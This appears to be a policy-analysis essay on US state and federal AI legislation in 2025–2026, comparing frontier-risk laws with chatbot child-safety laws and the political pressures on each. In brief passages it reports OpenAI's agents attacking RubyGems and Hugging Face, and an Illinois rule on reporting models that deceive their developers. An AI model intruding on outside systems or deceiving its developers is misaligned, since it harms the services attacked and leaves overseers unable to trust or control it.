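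New York weakened its law in a similar way. Alex Bores, the Democratic assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, sent a draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and revised the bill repeatedly after they commented. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of changes, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the legislature has since adopted the terms her office wanted. The amended act is close to SB 53, which contains no such prohibition.

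Opponents have also targeted the sponsor, Bores. When he ran for Congress, his campaign was the first target of Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by venture capital firms and AI companies.

But companies also lobby over chatbot bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the frontier law in Illinois. Lobbying is therefore a better explanation for why frontier laws require so little than for why there are so few of them.

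### Two bills in Utah

Utah offers the clearest comparison, because Fiefia sponsored a frontier bill and a chatbot bill in the same session. The frontier bill, HB 286, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It combined the two aims that, according to the charge, compete with each other. A large developer would have had to publish one plan for severe risks to the public and another for protecting children, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued a developer that punished them. Fiefia had already removed a requirement for an outside audit, according to the Daily Herald.

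A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. Then, on February 12, the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called unfixable and contrary to the administration's AI agenda (White House, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). The memo gave no legal argument and suggested no amendments. The House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), so Broadband Breakfast was mistaken in reporting that the bill died in the state Senate.

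Fiefia's chatbot bill continued through the legislature. It would have required companion chatbots to remind users hourly that they aren't human and banned the chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with the bill. He was more sympathetic to the White House about HB 286, because he could understand federal concern about states legislating on national security, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. The House passed the chatbot bill 68 to 1.

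Both bills had the same sponsor and faced the same House in the same month, so differences in public mood or in feelings about social media can hardly explain why only one passed. Fiefia told NPR that the memo stopped HB 286 (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). He has an interest in blaming outsiders, but the timing supports his account.

The chatbot bill later fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, so its advantage was smaller than the House vote suggests. The White House also opposed AI bills that weren't about frontier risks. It asked lawmakers in several Republican states to change AI legislation, Axios reported in *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). In Florida, the House speaker said he shared the White House's view and refused to bring up an "AI Bill of Rights" backed by Governor Ron DeSantis.

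The national pattern fits White House pressure fairly well. Of the 14 states that passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, eight were under full Republican control, while every state with a full frontier safety law is run by Democrats. Republican lawmakers have more to lose by defying a Republican president, but they may also be warier of regulating how companies build their products.

### Did the child-safety exception steer the states?

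In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump told his advisers to leave child safety and data centers out of the preemption they would propose to Congress. Legislators could have read this as a list of subjects that were safe to legislate on. Babwah Brennen thinks the exceptions may have limited the order's chilling effect, though he expects that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

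The data center figures are a reason for caution about concluding that the order's exceptions strongly redirected state legislators. If they had, data center laws should have multiplied along with chatbot laws, but states passed 28 data center laws in the first half of 2026, compared with 27 in the same months of 2025. The content of these laws did change, as legislators moved from tax breaks toward restrictions, but anger over electricity bills could explain that shift even if the order had no effect.

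States with more federal money at risk weren't clearly less likely to pass AI laws either. By July, states without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in federal broadband grants at stake, compared with $742 million for those that had passed one. But the first group included California, which had a large grant and had not yet acted. Moving it to the second group reverses the gap.

Half of HB 286 was about child protection, but the child-safety exception did not save the bill. Fiefia's Senate co-sponsor said the administration had brought up national security, but he did not elaborate when reporters asked, according to KUER (2026). Putting child protection in the same bill as frontier risks seems to have exposed it to the opposition that the frontier half attracted.

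The child-safety exception is also connected to the social media lesson, since it grew partly out of Marsha Blackburn's defense of state child-safety laws. Regret over social media may therefore have moved states toward chatbots indirectly, by leading Washington to promise to leave children's safety to the states. This is the most plausible way the comparison could have reduced frontier legislation, but it depended on the White House already opposing state frontier laws.

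### What the sponsors of frontier laws said

Most of the people who wrote frontier AI laws used the comparison with social media, which would be surprising if it had led lawmakers away from frontier risks.

Wiener is the partial exception, because SB 53 owes more to the fears of AI researchers than to regret over social media. He became interested at dinners and salons in San Francisco, where people from AI laboratories and startups described the dangers they saw and worried that only voluntary pledges guarded against them. He brought up social media mainly to describe public opinion. People value it, he said, but also see the damage and think "maybe we should have done something about that." He said the same about data privacy.

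In New York, the comparison is tied more directly to frontier risks. Bores said he didn't want Congress to be trying to "graft on policies" 10 to 20 years late, as it is with social media. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which campaigned for the RAISE Act, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the act would prevent a repeat of how policymakers handled social media. Bores also supports chatbot rules for children and has written bills on deepfakes. He focused the RAISE Act on catastrophic risk because he thought other legislation wasn't addressing it.

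The clearest case is Illinois, where a lawmaker used the comparison to argue for a law about weapons and cyberattacks. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that lawmakers had got social media wrong and "cannot afford to get AI wrong at an even greater scale," according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, instead compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel.

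SB 315 follows the California and New York laws and adds yearly outside audits. It requires companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, and sets penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* shows that it has the same gap as SB 53, because its rule on reporting models that deceive their developers excludes controlled tests. The audits and most other duties begin in 2028. WTOP News puts the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 million, but an earlier CBS News report, *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, puts it at $1 billion, the same as California's.

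In Utah, supporters of HB 286 used social media and a teenager's death to argue for a frontier bill. When Fiefia introduced it, Billen said people had learned from social media not to trust technology companies to protect families voluntarily, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. On the House floor, Fiefia said a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He blamed a company that he said had rushed a product out ahead of a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols. A company in a rush could just as easily release a model with dangerous hacking skills too early, so a single rule requiring companies to keep their safety promises could address both dangers.

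Parents whose children had died from online harms also took up the bill. After the White House memo, the group ParentsRISE! wrote to Utah's leaders that it was "watching the same deadly cycle begin again."

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties for the largest developers | Use of the social media lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework; incident reports, usually within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Sponsor mentioned public regret, but the bill had other origins |
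| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025, then amended | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Author and supporters used it |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Senate sponsor used it; House sponsor chose other comparisons |
| HB 286, Utah | Set aside without a final vote | Public safety plan; child protection plan; incident reports within 15 days | Supporters used it |

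Politicians often pick a comparison after they have picked a bill, so these remarks don't prove that regret over social media produced any frontier AI law. They do show that legislators can use the lesson of social media to argue for rules on catastrophic risk without much difficulty. The sponsors drew a warning about delay from social media, but their remedies, such as published safety frameworks, came from commitments AI companies had already made.

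### Does one worry crowd out another?

A busy legislature might still neglect one danger while it deals with another, though this is less likely in the states than in Congress. Bores pointed out that New York passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27. According to RiverBender, Senate Democrats in Illinois introduced SB 315 in a package of eight AI bills, and the legislature also passed a law on children's use of social media. Illinois worked on children's safety and still passed the country's strictest audit rule for frontier developers.

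Congress has spent more time on child safety than on frontier risks. The first Kids Online Safety Act came four years before Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. But of the child safety bills, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act has become law. If child safety had displaced frontier risks, Congress would probably have passed more of those bills. The same obstacles seem to have blocked legislation on both issues.

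Individual members also work on both subjects. A month before Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing program before release. Sponsoring a bill takes little effort, and it doesn't show which of the two a senator would fight for. But few senators have invoked social media as often as these two, and they still proposed one of the most demanding frontier bills in Congress.

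Most experiments on whether one AI worry displaces another among the public have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms, as some critics argue, rather than the reverse. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with.

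That is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee chair has to choose which bill gets a hearing, whereas a reader can hold two concerns at once. It also doesn't directly show whether years of attention to platform-style harm leave legislators less interested in frontier models.

Some writers cite regret over social media as a reason to legislate on both frontier risks and consumer harms from AI. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) begin by blaming Section 230 for letting platforms spread disinformation and endanger children's mental health. They then propose two laws. One would deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and they point to the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have imposed duties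 on developers and had the Commerce Department write voluntary standards for frontier systems, with $100 million a year for testing. The other law, modeled on the Algorithmic Accountability Act of Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, would require companies to assess how their automated decisions affect consumers and try to reduce the harm.

Schonander and MacCarthy hope that leaving out jobs and energy would attract support from both parties. This seems more realistic for their frontier bill than for their consumer bill, which resembles the Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that legislators there replaced this spring. Passing the two bills separately, as Schonander and MacCarthy suggest, would at least keep a dispute over discrimination from blocking the rules on biological weapons. Utah's experience with a combined bill also suggests that the two should be separate.

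### The shift since September 2026

Frontier dangers gained lawmakers' attention within weeks this autumn, which suggests that the comparison with social media was not dominating it.

In early September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 percent. Reporters then learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all asked for more government oversight.

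House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on September 15, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged an expert briefing for his colleagues, ABC News reported. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were due to speak at the same AI conference. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy." Hawley, who had spent three years talking about children and the right to sue, opened his investigation of OpenAI's hacking.

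None of this depended on social media. An intrusion and a series of alarming statements from people in the industry did more to put frontier risk on the agenda than three years of arguments about acting early. That is a problem for the social media lesson, which was to act before an emergency. It also counts against the claim that the comparison drew lawmakers away from frontier risks, since they still noticed a new kind of danger once it had happened.

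Some critics thought the shift went much too far. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call the mood "mass panic," which they consider the worst setting for making good policy. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are burning through money. They also object to Amodei's suggestion that the biggest companies should be allowed to coordinate. The leading companies are reportedly setting up a standards body, which Wimbish and Dayen describe as a step toward a cartel. They would rather use existing law.

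The warning about coordination deserves attention because an agreement among a few rivals to release models more slowly could protect the public but also keep out competitors and hold up prices. Congress would need to write any exemption from antitrust law narrowly. Existing law can address some of the risks, as California's suit against OpenAI shows, but that suit came four months after the attack. A company with money troubles can still have real safety problems, and the intrusion into Hugging Face happened regardless of the state of OpenAI's finances.

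The November elections then changed who will write the rules. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about dangerous models rather than their electricity bills. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which could matter for frontier AI laws, since only Democratic states have passed them so far.

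House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Congress had no equivalent group in the early years of social media.

Meanwhile, Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her revision would let stricter state laws survive, expand the July version's incident reports, and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Platform rules have no similar requirement for self-improvement because news feeds do not design their successors.

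Trahan may go ahead with the changes without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to them. Doing so would strengthen the bill but make it harder to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

Frontier bills will also compete for time in the new Congress, mostly with subjects other than social media. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies' safety disclosures, but also data centers, government surveillance and the administration's dealings with the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive lost his job over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and got it back after Trump intervened. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.
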